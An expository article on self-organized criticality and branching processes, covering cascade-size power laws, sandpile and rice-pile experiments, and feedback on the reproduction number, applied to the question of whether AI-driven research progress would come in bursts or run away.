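# Self-organized criticality in science and technology, and whether AI progress near a critical point would come in bursts

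## Cascades, critical points and the question about AI

Self-organized criticality (SOC), a concept from statistical physics, describes systems in which one event can set off others, and which move by their own dynamics to the point where each event sets off, on average, one more. At that point, most chains of events stop almost at once, but a few spread through the whole system. Physicists first used the concept for electrical noise and piles of sand, then for earthquakes and other natural hazards. Some physicists and economists now apply it to science and technology, where the events are ideas or inventions that lead to further ones. If they are right, the concept is relevant to how artificial intelligence will progress. AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI systems, and the resulting improvements might come in large bursts that die down, or in a chain that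 keeps growing.

### One idea and its descendants

Suppose a new idea can lead directly to at most two others, and a separate coin toss decides each one. The idea then leads to no others with probability 1/4, to one with probability 1/2, and to two with probability 1/4. The same rule applies to every idea that follows. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) works through this arithmetic for earthquakes, in which one slipping patch of a fault may make other patches slip.

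In one possible run, the first idea triggers two more. One of these triggers nothing, and the other triggers two. Those two trigger a single idea between them, and the chain ends there. The whole chain is a cascade, and its size is the number of ideas in it, here six. The first idea is the seed, meaning that no earlier idea triggered it. Each step from an idea to the ideas it directly triggers is a generation. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of ideas that one idea directly triggers. For two fair coins, R is exactly 1.

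Across thousands of seeds, a quarter of the cascades end with the seed itself. The formulas of Corral and Font-Clos imply that 60% have died out by the fifth generation and 74% by the tenth. Yet the tenth generation still averages one idea per cascade, including the cascades that have died out, so the surviving quarter must average nearly four ideas each in that generation. The largest cascades come from these survivors. About one cascade in nine reaches 100 ideas, and about one in ninety reaches 10,000. Large and small cascades start from the same kind of seed and use the same coins, so only chance determines which ones grow large.

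The critical point is R = 1, and a slight bias in the coins moves R away from it. With a 45% chance of success on each toss, R is 0.9. Each generation is on average a tenth smaller than the last, every cascade dies out, and the average cascade contains ten ideas (at R = 0.99 it contains a hundred). At R = 1 every cascade still dies out eventually, but the average size is infinite because of rare, very large cascades. Above 1, a cascade may die out or may keep growing until something outside it, such as a shortage of material, stops it. With a 55% chance of success, for example, R is 1.1 and about two thirds of cascades still die out. A system with R slightly below or slightly above 1 is called near-critical.

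R is different from r, the returns exponent in economic growth models. In an example from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, r equals 2 if doubling the number of researchers quadruples software efficiency.

### Heavy tails and power laws

Most people's intuitions about size come from quantities like human height, which follow a bell curve. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the physicist Newman contrasts heights with the populations of American towns. The tallest man on record measured 272 centimetres and the shortest 57, a ratio of 4.8. In 2000 New York had eight million inhabitants and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000. Town sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are far more common than a bell curve would allow.

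A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the frequency of events of size s falls as s raised to a fixed negative power. If that power is −2, events of size 20 are a quarter as common as events of size 10, and events of size two million are a quarter as common as events of size one million. Doubling the size reduces the frequency by the same factor at any size. Under a bell curve, that factor grows rapidly with distance from the average. Values more than four standard deviations above the average are about 700 times rarer than values more than two above it, and values more than eight above it are about fifty billion times rarer than values more than four above it.

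Clauset (2019), *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates the difference by supposing that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the real average of about 1.7 metres. Nearly 60,000 people would then be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Anyone measuring these people one by one would find long runs of tiny heights and conclude that the average was small, until a single giant sharply raised the estimate. For some power laws, including the one that critical cascades follow, the average never settles, however many cases one collects. Real systems are finite, so in practice a power law holds only up to some cutoff, beyond which the frequencies drop much faster.

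The same power law can be plotted in three ways, each with a different exponent, so published exponents should be converted to the same kind before they are compared. The density gives the frequency of each size, and its exponent for critical cascades is 1.5. The cumulative distribution gives the share of cascades that reach at least a given size, and its exponent is always one less, here 0.5. A rank plot orders the cases from largest to smallest and plots size against rank. This is equivalent to swapping the axes of the cumulative plot, so the exponent becomes the inverse, here 2. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) gives a cumulative exponent of about 1.5 for the revenues of the top Hollywood films. This could be mistaken for a match with critical cascades, whose density exponent is 1.5, but the density exponent for the films is about 2.5.

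### From flicker noise to economies and wars

Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, proposed that a system might reach a critical point on its own. In *Self-Organized Criticality* (1987), they set out to explain flicker noise, a pattern of fluctuation in which slow swings are stronger than fast ones. It occurs in electrical resistors, the flow of the Nile and the light of stars, but nobody had a general theory of it. Physicists already knew that power laws appear at critical points, such as the exact temperature at which a piece of iron loses its magnetism. But an experimenter has to set that temperature, and no one adjusts natural systems such as the Nile to a critical point.

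They proposed that in some systems the critical point is an attractor, a state that the system approaches from wherever it starts. They illustrated this with a pile of sand. A pile that is too steep collapses until it is barely stable. In a longer paper, *Self-organized criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988) add that a flat pile grows steeper as grains are added one at a time, until it too is barely stable. After that, the next grain may move nothing or may start an avalanche of any size up to that of the pile. The support for this came from computer simulations with very simple rules, not from measurements on sand, but it was enough to start a field. Pruessner, in *The Physics of Fractals*, attributes part of the original paper's success to its timing. A year earlier, the physicist Leo Kadanoff had asked what physics lay behind fractals, shapes that look alike at every scale, and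 the paper seemed to offer the perfect answer.

The 1988 paper by Bak and colleagues already mentions economics, and lists stock price indices among the things that show flicker noise. In 1993 Bak turned to the economy itself with Kan Chen, José Scheinkman and Michael Woodford. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, describes the puzzle they addressed. A large economy contains so many firms that small independent shocks should cancel out, yet national output fluctuates substantially from year to year. They suggested that the economy is inherently fragile, so a small shock can spread from firm to firm. Bouchaud is sympathetic but warns that an analogy is not a proof, and that the real mechanism may be different.

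*Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) cites a 2003 article on the sizes of wars by the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman, subtitled "From billiard balls to sandpiles". Clauset examined the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and found that battle deaths in the 51 largest fit a power law with a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07, very close to the 1.5 of a critical cascade. But a matching exponent alone cannot show that wars grow as cascades do, and Clauset notes that a power law is only sometimes a sign of feedback between events.

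When the model is applied to science and technology, papers, patents and inventions take the place of grains of sand. For AI, the events are improvements to AI systems, and one improvement triggers another when it helps human or AI researchers find it. Most of the attention has gone to the runaway side of the critical point. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, argues that automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* makes a comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces slightly fewer than one new neutron on average and runs away if it produces slightly more. A little extra uranium is enough to move the reaction from the first case to the second.

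*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives the comparison a mathematical form. Its model has a reproduction number that compares how much each gain in AI helps further research with how quickly that research gets harder. This number has the same threshold as R but is a different quantity, because it compares rates of gain rather than counting events. The effects of a gain compound when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Progress in the model can be fast even below 1, so speed alone does not show which side of the threshold AI is on. Some feedback might also keep pushing R back towards 1, as in self-organized criticality, and AI progress would then alternate between quiet spells and bursts.

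### Five claims

To get from the statistics of innovation to that conclusion, one needs five separate claims:

1. The sizes of innovations are heavy-tailed.
2. They are heavy-tailed because innovations trigger one another.
3. R is close to 1.
4. Science and technology drive themselves to R = 1.
5. AI progress would therefore come in bursts and would not run away.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

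Heavy tails can arise without one event triggering others. Tsunamis follow a power law, but Corral and Font-Clos deny that self-organized criticality produces it, because earthquakes, landslides and meteorites drive tsunamis violently from outside. An innovation could likewise be large because something behind it, such as the laboratory or the market, was already large. Bouchaud describes an economic theory of this type by Xavier Gabaix, in which firm sizes follow a power law, so trouble at one giant firm affects the national figures even if it doesn't spread. According to Newman, the conventional view is that many mechanisms produce power laws, and that different ones apply to different cases.

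Innovations can trigger one another in cascades with heavy-tailed sizes even when R is well below 1 and the system is far from critical. If each coin in the example succeeds a quarter of the time, R is 0.5, and only about one cascade in a million exceeds 35 ideas. Large cascades are this rare only because no idea in the example can have more than two direct successors. If a very rare idea, perhaps a new instrument, could lead directly to thousands of others, R could stay at 0.5 while the cascade sizes became heavy-tailed.

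A measured R close to 1 would not show that the system moved there by itself. Corral and Font-Clos imagine a set of isolated islands, each with a population that reproduces at its own fixed rate R. Where R is below 1, the population vanishes. Where R is well above 1, it either vanishes or explodes, exhausts its resources and collapses. A visitor who arrives much later finds only populations with R near 1, although no island ever changed its rate. Scientific fields that last long enough for anyone to study could be survivors of the same sort. R might also be in the middle of a sweep, a steady drift through the critical point, so that someone happens to measure it near 1 even though nothing holds it there.

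The step from self-organization to harmless bursts is perhaps the weakest of all. In one version of the sandpile that Bouchaud analyses, the slope keeps rising past the critical point until a landslide brings down the entire pile, and then it builds up again. This pile organizes itself, yet only its size limits its landslides. Bouchaud's example of self-organization in society is an epidemic in which people take precautions as a virus spreads and relax when it recedes, which keeps R near 1. That works only if people react quickly enough. A feedback that restrained R over years or decades, while humans did the research, might be too slow for research done by AI. Bursts are also distinct only under slow driving, when new seeds arrive rarely enough for one cascade to end before the next begins. If AI systems produced seeds constantly, the cascades would overlap, and progress might rise fairly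 smoothly, with neither separate bursts nor a runaway.

AI progress could also come in bursts without self-organized criticality. In Burtsev's model, a self-amplifying period can end because research gets harder, even if nothing returns the system to its critical point. Refuting the fourth claim would therefore not show that AI progress must run away.

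## Theory: cascade sizes below, at and above the critical point

The mathematics linking R to cascade size is about a century older than self-organized criticality. In the 1870s the statistician Francis Galton wanted to know why prominent English families died out, so he and the mathematician Henry Watson modelled each man as having a random number of sons. Mathematicians now call this a branching process. According to Corral and Font-Clos, Stanislaw Ulam and David Hawkins worked it out again at Los Alamos during the Second World War, for neutrons in a chain reaction, apparently without knowing of the earlier work. The same equations apply to sons, neutrons and ideas, provided that each one triggers its successors independently of the rest.

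### From the triggering rule to the size distribution

In the earlier two-coin example, an idea can have at most two direct successors. Under a less restrictive rule, an event has very many possible successors, each with a small chance of occurring. The number that occur then follows a Poisson distribution, in which an event triggers k others with probability e^(−R) R^k / k!. At R = 1, 37% of events trigger nothing, 37% trigger one event, 18% trigger two and 8% trigger three or more.

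In a cascade of S events, every event except the seed has a parent inside the cascade, so the S events together trigger exactly S − 1. The sum of independent Poisson numbers is also Poisson, here with mean RS, so the total equals S − 1 with probability e^(−RS) (RS)^(S−1) / (S−1)!.

This figure is too high, because it includes sequences in which the cascade would have stopped early. Suppose three events trigger two, none and none. If the seed is the event that triggers two, the cascade has three events. If the seed triggers none, the cascade ends at once. Of the three rotations of the sequence (2-0-0, 0-2-0 and 0-0-2), only 2-0-0 works. A theorem in combinatorics guarantees that for any S exactly one rotation in S works, so dividing by S gives the correct distribution:

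P(S) = e^(−RS) (RS)^(S−1) / S!

*Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) gives a longer derivation of this formula, for a model in which scientists copy citations from one another's papers. *Critical and Near-Critical Branching Processes* (Adami and Chu) gives the general version, which holds for any triggering rule: P(S) is 1/S times the probability that S events trigger a total of S − 1 others.

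The factorial hides the shape of the distribution. Stirling's formula replaces S! by √(2πS) (S/e)^S, which is accurate for large S. Most of the powers of S then cancel, leaving

P(S) ≈ S^(−3/2) e^(−S/S_c) / (R√(2π)), where S_c = 1/(R − 1 − ln R).

At R = 1 the approximation is within 1% of the exact value for cascades of ten events. The factor S^(−3/2) is the power law of critical cascades and is the same for every R, while the exponential factor produces the cutoff. When R is close to 1, R − 1 − ln R is approximately (1−R)²/2, so the cutoff lies near 2/(1−R)². Far below that size the exponential is almost 1, and cascade sizes nearly follow the critical power law. At R = 1 the cutoff is infinite, so the power law extends to arbitrarily large cascades.

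The seed triggers R events on average, these trigger R² on average, and so on, so the mean cascade size is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1−R).

| R | Mean size, 1/(1−R) | Approximate cutoff, 2/(1−R)² | Share of cascades larger than that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 1 in 53 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The exact cutoffs are about 5, 187 and 19,900, so the approximation is poor only at R = 0.5. Moving ten times closer to the critical point multiplies the mean size by ten but the cutoff by a hundred. At R = 0.99, roughly one cascade in 220 exceeds 4,500 events, and these cascades contain half of all events.

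Because of the square in the cutoff, R is hard to estimate from a short record. R = 0.9 and R = 1 predict nearly the same distribution for cascades of up to a few dozen events, so a record with no larger cascades can hardly distinguish them. Adami and Chu computed the curves for sizes up to about 10,000 and found that they bend gradually from a power law towards an exponential as R moves away from 1, with no trace of the power law left at R = 0.5.

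The mathematician Richard Otter proved in 1949 that critical cascades follow the 3/2 law under any triggering rule with a finite variance, not only the Poisson rule. Garcia-Millan, Pausch and colleagues (2018), in *Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes*, show that near the critical point only the mean and variance of the number of events each event triggers affect the results. Their formulas put the cutoff near 2σ²/(1−R)², where σ² is the variance. Near the critical point, σ² is about 1 for a Poisson rule and about 1/2 for two coins, so at R = 0.9 the cutoff is about 200 for the Poisson rule and about 100 for the coins. If triggering is so heavy-tailed that the variance is infinite, the exponent changes. Bouchaud gives it as 1 + 1/α when the frequency of triggering n events falls as n^(−1−α), with α between 1 and 2.

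### How long cascades last

At R = 1, the probability that a cascade is still active after T generations is about 2/T, so about one in fifty reaches generation 100. The frequency of cascades that last exactly T generations falls as T^(−2). Each generation still averages one event per cascade, counting the cascades that have ended, so those still active must average about T/2 events in generation T. Their total size grows as T². The size and duration laws therefore agree, since the chance of exceeding a size S falls as S^(−1/2), which is proportional to 1/T. Below the critical point, durations also have a cutoff, at about 1/(1−R) generations, or 100 generations at R = 0.99.

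Garcia-Millan and colleagues also calculated how activity changes, on average, over the life of a cascade that dies at a given time. At the critical point it follows a parabola, rising for the first half of the cascade's life and falling for the second. By their formula, critical Poisson cascades that last 100 generations average about 25 events in the middle generation and about 1,700 events in total. A cascade can therefore grow for fifty generations and still die out on its own.

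### Slightly above the critical point

Let x be the chance that a cascade never dies. Each event that the seed triggers starts a branch of its own, which survives with the same chance x, so the number of surviving branches follows a Poisson distribution with mean Rx. The whole cascade dies only if that number is zero, which gives

x = 1 − e^(−Rx).

Below and at the critical point, the only solution is x = 0. Just above it, a second solution appears at approximately x = 2(R−1). For R = 1.05, the approximation gives 10% and the exact equation gives 9.4%.

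For other triggering rules, Corral and Font-Clos divide 2(R−1) by the variance to estimate the share of cascades that survive. With the same mean, a larger variance leaves more events that trigger nothing, so more cascades end in their first few generations. At R = 1.1, a third of cascades survive under the two-coin rule, compared with 18% under the Poisson rule, which has a larger variance.

These probabilities are per seed, so the chance that at least one cascade never dies out grows with each new seed. At R = 1.05, that chance is about 50% after seven seeds and 99% after 47. If R stays above 1 and seeds keep arriving, a runaway cascade will eventually happen.

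A Poisson cascade at R = 1.05 that dies out has exactly the same statistics as one at R = 0.952 (1.05 multiplied by the 90.6% chance of dying out). Its mean size is about 21 and its cutoff is about 830. Someone with a complete catalogue of finished cascades therefore could not tell which value of R had produced it. They would need to know the relative number of unfinished cascades, or see one of them continue to grow.

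That growth is slow at first. At 5% per generation, a surviving cascade eventually doubles about every 14 generations, which could be 14 years or 14 weeks depending on how long one event takes to trigger the next. The early stages of a single cascade are also weak evidence about R. Among cascades still alive at generation 20, the average number of events in that generation is about 7 at R = 0.95, 11 at R = 1 and 19 at R = 1.05, but individual counts vary widely around each average. Even at R = 1.05, about a third of the cascades alive at generation 20 will eventually die out.

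### A constant stream of seeds

So far each cascade has had the system to itself. Real systems receive new seeds all the time, and an observer often sees only the total activity. Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, use a simple rule for this case: if one generation contains A events, the next contains RA + h on average, where h is the average number of seeds per generation. Above R = 1 the total grows exponentially. Below 1 it settles around a mean M that reproduces itself, so M = RM + h, and

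M = h/(1−R).

If the seeds also arrive as a Poisson stream, the variance V follows in one more step. Part of the variation in the next generation is fresh Poisson scatter, whose variance equals the mean M. The rest comes from the current generation, with its variance multiplied by R². In a steady state V = M + R²V, so V = M/(1−R²). The standard deviation divided by the mean, a measure of how large the fluctuations look, is then

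√V / M = 1/√(h(1+R)).

In a system with R = 0.99 and h = 0.01, a seed arrives on average once in a hundred generations. The mean activity is one event per generation, and the standard deviation is seven times the mean. More than nine generations in ten contain no events, and the rest belong to occasional cascades, a few of them very large. This is slow driving, or close to it, and the activity clearly comes in bursts.

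With h = 1,000, the mean is 100,000 events per generation and the standard deviation is about 2,240, or 2.2% of the mean. Roughly 8,000 cascades are running at any moment, and their sizes follow the same 3/2 law with the same cutoff near 20,000. A cascade of 20,000 events lasts a few hundred generations and typically peaks at fewer than 200 events per generation. That is a large burst in the sparsely seeded system, but here it changes the total per generation by less than 0.2%.

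With h fixed, raising R from 0 to nearly 1 reduces relative fluctuations by a factor of only about 1.4, because the mean grows slightly faster than the standard deviation. But fluctuations last longer near the critical point. Spitzner, Dehning and colleagues (2020), in *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity*, show that the correlation between activity now and activity k generations later is R^k. This correlation falls to 1/e of its initial value after −1/ln R generations, which is 1.4 at R = 0.5, 9.5 at R = 0.9 and 99.5 at R = 0.99.

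It may be fairer to compare systems with the same total activity than with the same supply of seeds. A total of 100,000 events per generation could consist entirely of seeds (R = 0), or of 1,000 seeds and their descendants (R = 0.99). The relative fluctuations are 0.3% in the first case and 2.2% in the second. Being near the critical point therefore makes fluctuations seven times larger, but it also makes them last about a hundred generations instead of one. Similarly, in Bouchaud's simplest example of an unstable equilibrium, random shocks disturb a quantity and a restoring force pulls it back. Making the force a hundred times weaker makes deviations last a hundred times longer but only ten times larger. A near-critical system with plentiful seeds would therefore show long, shallow swings, which are easy to mistake for changes of trend.

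The slow fading can be used to estimate R from total activity, even when most events go unrecorded. Wilting and Priesemann show that random gaps in the record weaken all the correlations between time steps by the same factor but don't change how fast they decay. In a simulated network with R = 0.9, the usual method, which compares only neighbouring time steps, gave 0.047 from data on 1% of the units. Their method, which fits the decay over many steps, gave the right value. From German case reports, it gave 0.98 for norovirus and 0.88 for measles. The method requires R and the seeding rate to stay steady, which is a strong assumption for a field of research observed over decades.

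Adami and Chu note that in a steady state, seeds make up a fraction 1 − R of all events, so R approaches 1 only as seeds become rare relative to triggered events. They applied this to fossil marine animals, treating each order as a cascade of families. The record contains 0.115 orders per family, which implies an R of about 0.9, and the curve calculated from that ratio alone matched the observed numbers of families per order. But seeds can be a small share of events and still be frequent. They are 1% of events in both of the systems at R = 0.99 above, and only the one with h = 0.01 has visible bursts.

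In networks, cascades that start separately can also merge. *Criticality in spreading processes without time-scale separation and the critical brain hypothesis* (2019) finds that, because of this merging, any spontaneous seeding changes the exponents at the transition. Tracing each event to its cause can avoid part of this problem. In *Neutral theory and scale-free neural dynamics* (2017), simulated cascades that ran one at a time followed a power law only at the critical point. When many ran at once in a persistently active network, cascades traced by cause had the exponents of critical branching at several different activation rates. This is expected because, in a steady state with very few spontaneous seeds, each event must trigger one new event on average, whatever the activation rate. Cascades traced by cause could therefore follow a 3/2 law even when total activity showed no bursts.

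Strong stimulation can have a similar effect in the brain. Tian, Tan and colleagues (2023) note in *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain* that a very strong stimulus can make neural activity more intense but less variable, and can move the brain away from its critical point. In the branching model, a larger h leaves R unchanged, so seeding can hide the bursts even when the system's distance from the critical point stays the same.

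### Where the assumptions matter

All of these formulas assume that events trigger their successors independently, which may not be true of ideas. Two ideas can lead to the same third idea, so a cascade that has already covered most of a field will produce fewer successors than the model predicts. Other ideas require combining two earlier ones. The chance of a new idea then rises with the number already available, and growth above the critical point could be faster than exponential.

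The model also assigns every event the same R at all times. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, describe branching in which R changes at random from one generation to the next. Such a process can be critical on average without its cascade sizes following a power law. If R differs between cascades, with values spread evenly up to about 1, the exponent rises from 3/2 to 2, as Simkin and Roychowdhury calculated for papers of differing appeal. A sweep through the critical point also produces an exponent of 2. An exponent of 2 therefore does not rule out innovations triggering one another, and a measured exponent of 3/2 supports the simple model only if R is roughly the same for every event.

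Finally, S counts every event equally, regardless of its importance. At the critical point this may matter little. If the importance of a single event has a finite average, the total importance of a very large cascade is roughly proportional to its size, so the 3/2 law still applies. Far below the critical point it matters more. At R = 0.5 few cascades exceed eight events, but one of those events might be as important as the transistor. The importance of cascades would then have a heavy tail that their sizes lack, and that tail would not be evidence about R.

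## Theory: how a system could drive itself to the critical point

The formulas for branching processes show what happens at each value of R, but not what sets R. A system that organizes itself needs a process that raises R when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld built their sandpile model to show such a process, and a small sandpile can be worked through by hand.

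### Two piles worked by hand

The model is a grid of squares, each holding some grains. A grain lands on a square chosen at random. Any square with four grains topples, passing one grain to each of its four neighbours, which can make them topple too. Squares at the edge have fewer neighbours, so when one topples, one grain leaves the grid, or two at a corner. The next grain lands only when every square holds three or fewer. Each toppling is an event, and a cascade is all the topplings that follow from one added grain.

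Suppose a grain lands on the centre of the pile on the left:

```
1 2 1        1 3 2
2 3 3   →    3 1 0
0 1 2        0 2 3
```

The centre now has four grains and topples. Its right-hand neighbour already had three, so it topples as well and loses one grain over the edge. No other square has reached four, so the cascade ends after two topplings.

Now suppose every square starts with three grains, and a grain again lands on the centre. Each arrow is one generation:

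```
3 3 3       3 4 3       5 0 5       1 3 1
3 4 3   →   4 0 4   →   0 4 0   →   3 0 3
3 3 3       3 4 3       5 0 5       1 3 1
```

The centre topples, then the four squares beside it, then the four corners and the centre together. That makes 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 topplings. The side squares send 4 grains off the table and the corners send 8, so 12 grains leave and 16 remain.

The added grain was the same in both cases, so the second cascade was larger only because of the state of the pile. That cascade left the pile emptier, with an average of 1.8 grains per square instead of 3, so the next few grains will probably cause less toppling.

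A sandpile can be critical even when many of its squares are well short of toppling. On a very large grid, the average settles at 17/8, or 2.125 grains per square, according to *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015), and most added grains cause little or no toppling. Criticality requires only that a small disturbance can sometimes spread across the whole system. Watkins and colleagues warn against the common misreading that every part of a critical system is about to give way.

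### Why the pile stays near its critical slope

When the pile is sparse, cascades are small and few reach the edge, so grains arrive faster than they leave and the pile fills up. When it is too full, cascades often reach the edge and carry off many grains at once. The pile settles where one grain leaves, on average, for each grain that arrives.

This balance also determines the average size of a cascade. Grains wander at random, so the number of moves they need to reach the edge grows with the square of the distance. The average is 0.82 topplings per added grain on a 3×3 grid and about 366 on a 100×100 grid. It keeps growing with the grid, which could not happen in a branching process with a fixed R below 1.

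Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues explain the mechanism in *Paths to Self-Organized Criticality* by first considering a table that grains can neither enter nor leave. In their model, a site holding two or more grains sends two of them to randomly chosen neighbours. Movement soon stops if the density of grains is low, but continues indefinitely above a critical density. In simulations, this density was 0.9486 grains per site on a line and 0.7169 on a square grid. An experimenter would have to set the density to the critical value by hand.

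They then open the edges, so that moving grains can leave, and add a grain only when nothing is moving. The density therefore falls during movement and rises when movement stops. It can settle only at the critical value, which the simulated density approached as the line grew longer.

But someone has to watch the whole pile to know when to add the next grain, so the system is hardly organizing itself. Dickman and colleagues call this supervisor a baby-sitter. The alternative is to add grains at a constant, extremely low rate. Dickman, Vespignani and Zapperi, in *Self-organized criticality as an absorbing-state phase transition*, show that the pile is critical only when the rates of addition and loss are both vanishingly small. *Paths to Self-Organized Criticality* concludes that "there are no self-tuning critical points", since someone or something must still set these rates. That seems a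 little harsh, because nature can supply a very low rate much more easily than a density of exactly 0.7169. Still, a claim of self-organized criticality is largely about relative speeds, which can be measured.

The original sandpile is a poor example of the theory it started, because physicists still disagree about its exponents after decades of simulation. Marković and Gros find that a density exponent of 1.31 fits its large cascades and 1.15 its small ones. Watkins and colleagues prefer S. S. Manna's version, which moves grains to random neighbours and has a clear power law. In two dimensions, neither model has the 3/2 exponent of a branching process, because a cascade can return to squares it has already visited, as it did at the centre of the full pile above.

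### Sand and rice

Experimenters soon tested the theory with real sand. In *Experimental study of critical mass fluctuations in an evolving sandpile* (1990), they dropped single grains onto a pile and recorded the size of each avalanche. In small piles, the avalanches had no typical size and the cutoff in avalanche size changed with the size of the pile, as the theory predicts. Large piles did not fit the theory. According to Dickman and colleagues, they produce big avalanches at regular intervals with little activity between them. Because of inertia, sand that starts to slide at one angle keeps going until the slope has dropped to a distinctly lower angle. The pile therefore jumps past its critical slope instead of settling there.

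Long grains of rice have less effective inertia. The best-known experiment with them was reported in *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice* (Frette, Christensen and Malthe-Sørenssen, 1996). Amaral and Lauritsen, in *Self-organized criticality in a rice-pile model*, summarize it as showing that a real pile can organize itself into a critical state, but only if the grains are elongated enough. Small avalanches of different energies were about equally common, and larger ones followed a power law with an exponent of about 2.0. *Energy avalanches in a rice-pile model* reproduces the flat part of the measured distribution in a simulation but gives an exponent of 1.53 for the larger ones, so the theory of even this simple system was incomplete.

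*Avalanche dynamics, surface roughening and self-organized criticality* (2003) reports a later experiment on a three-dimensional pile. Avalanche sizes had an exponent of 1.21 and a cutoff that grew roughly as the square of the pile's length. The cutoff's growth matters more than the exponent because it suggests that only the size of the pile limited its avalanches. In *Experimental study of self organized criticality on a three dimensional pile*, Aegerter, Lőrincz and colleagues also followed a pile as it grew. Its maximum slope rose gradually towards a critical value, which shows the self-organization directly rather than through its statistical effects.

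Dickman and colleagues think magnets and superconductors provide cleaner examples than any pile of grains. When an external magnetic field increases slowly, the boundaries between magnetized regions of a metal move in jumps, whose sizes follow a power law over more than a factor of a thousand. Each jump increases the magnetization, which creates an opposing field that restrains further jumps. The strength of this restraint depends on the shape of the sample, so experimenters could test the feedback directly by changing the shape. They found that the magnet approached its critical point when both the restraint and the external driving were weak.

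These results show that self-organization can happen in matter under restrictive conditions, but not that it is common. *Transition to Self-Organized Criticality in a Rice-Pile Model* quotes an earlier judgement that it occurs in some slowly driven granular systems but is not universal. Even Watkins and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea, held in 2015 that its central claim had been confirmed beyond dispute only in computer models.

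### Feedback on R

The sandpile has no explicit R. Zapperi, Lauritsen and Stanley, in *Self-Organized Branching Processes*, put its feedback into a branching process, where R is easy to follow. Each active site triggers two others with probability p and none otherwise, so R = 2p and the critical value of p is 1/2. A cascade can run for at most n generations, which stand for the distance to the edge of the pile, and the full tree has N = 2^(n+1) − 1 sites. If σ sites are active in the last generation, σ grains leave the system. After each cascade, p changes according to

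p_new = p + (1 − σ)/N.

The 1 is the grain that started the cascade. Since the last generation contains R^n active sites on average, the average change in p is (1 − R^n)/N. This is positive when R is below 1, negative when R is above 1, and zero only at the critical point.

With n = 10, N is 2,047. At R = 1, about 86% of cascades stop before the last generation, and each raises p by 1/2,047. The other 14% lose about seven grains each, so one of them cancels about six small cascades. At R = 0.9 the average cascade raises R by 0.0006, and at R = 1.1 it lowers R by 0.0016. When Zapperi and colleagues simulated the process, p moved to 1/2 from starting values above and below it. The cascades followed the 3/2 law up to a cutoff that grew with n.

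As the system grows, the feedback holds R closer to 1 but corrects it more slowly. The equation gives R a standard deviation of about 1/√N around 1, which is 2% for n = 10 and 0.07% for n = 20. Each cascade changes p by an amount proportional to 1/N, so after a disturbance R takes about 100 cascades to recover most of the way in the smaller system and about 52,000 in the larger one. A large system pushed above the critical point could therefore stay there for a long time.

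Where grains are lost also matters. In *Self-organized branching processes*, Lauritsen, Zapperi and Stanley let a fraction ε of topplings destroy their grains inside the system instead of passing them on. The feedback still brings p to 1/2, but only a fraction 1 − ε of topplings can trigger others, so R settles at 1 − ε. The system still organizes itself, but to a point below the critical one, so the size of its cascades has a cutoff however large the system is.

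Feedback can also come from a person or institution trying to keep a system stable. Bouchaud describes a 2011 model by Felix Patzelt and Klaus Pawelzik of someone balancing a stick on a fingertip. The person sees the stick's angle with some delay and error, and uses it to estimate how fast the stick is falling. This estimate is worst when the stick is nearly upright, because the stick is then barely moving. Good control therefore leads to occasional large mistakes, and the swings follow a power law, as they do in experiments with real sticks. Bouchaud suspects that regulators trying to stabilize an economy face the same difficulty.

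### Repeated sweeps through the critical point

In the self-organized branching process, R stays close to 1. In Bouchaud's sandpile, which keeps steepening until it collapses, R starts at zero and rises at a steady rate μ as sand accumulates. Grains begin to roll at a rate γ. The resulting cascades are too small to change the pile while R is below 1. Once R exceeds 1, each rolling grain has a probability R − 1 of starting the landslide that returns R to zero.

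Over many cycles, the pile spends equal time at every value of R from 0 to 1. Above 1, the time spent at each value falls off as exp(−γ(R−1)²/2μ), because a landslide becomes steadily more likely as R rises. If R rises by 0.01 between one rolling grain and the next, the landslide comes on average when R is about 1.13. If R rises a hundred times more slowly, the average is 1.013. Slower driving therefore reduces how far R overshoots 1, but every cycle still ends in a landslide.

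How often smaller cascades of each size occur depends on how long R spends near 1. The 3/2 law holds up to size S only while R is within roughly 1/√S of the critical point. Since R moves at a steady rate, the share of time it spends in that window is proportional to S^(−1/2). Multiplying this by the S^(−3/2) from the 3/2 law gives a frequency proportional to S^(−2). This frequency has no exponential cutoff, even though the pile is near its critical point for only a small part of each cycle.

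Physicists call landslides like these dragon kings, meaning events far larger or more frequent than the power law for smaller events would predict. Suppose a pile has a million sites and R rises by 0.01 per rolling grain. If triggering follows the Poisson rule, the S^(−2) law predicts a cascade of more than 100,000 events about once in 110,000 attempts, but landslides that clear the whole pile occur about once in 112. On a plot of frequency against size, these landslides form a hump at the far right that a line fitted to the smaller cascades would not predict.

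Real sand, with its regular large avalanches, seems closer to this model than to the self-organized branching process. Human institutions can behave similarly. In one of Bouchaud's examples, a railway operator moves its network steadily towards the critical point by cutting the spare time in its timetable to run more trains. Each cut causes only minor delays, which encourages the next, until delays spread across the whole network. The railway moves back from the critical point only after this breakdown, when regulators insist on longer margins.

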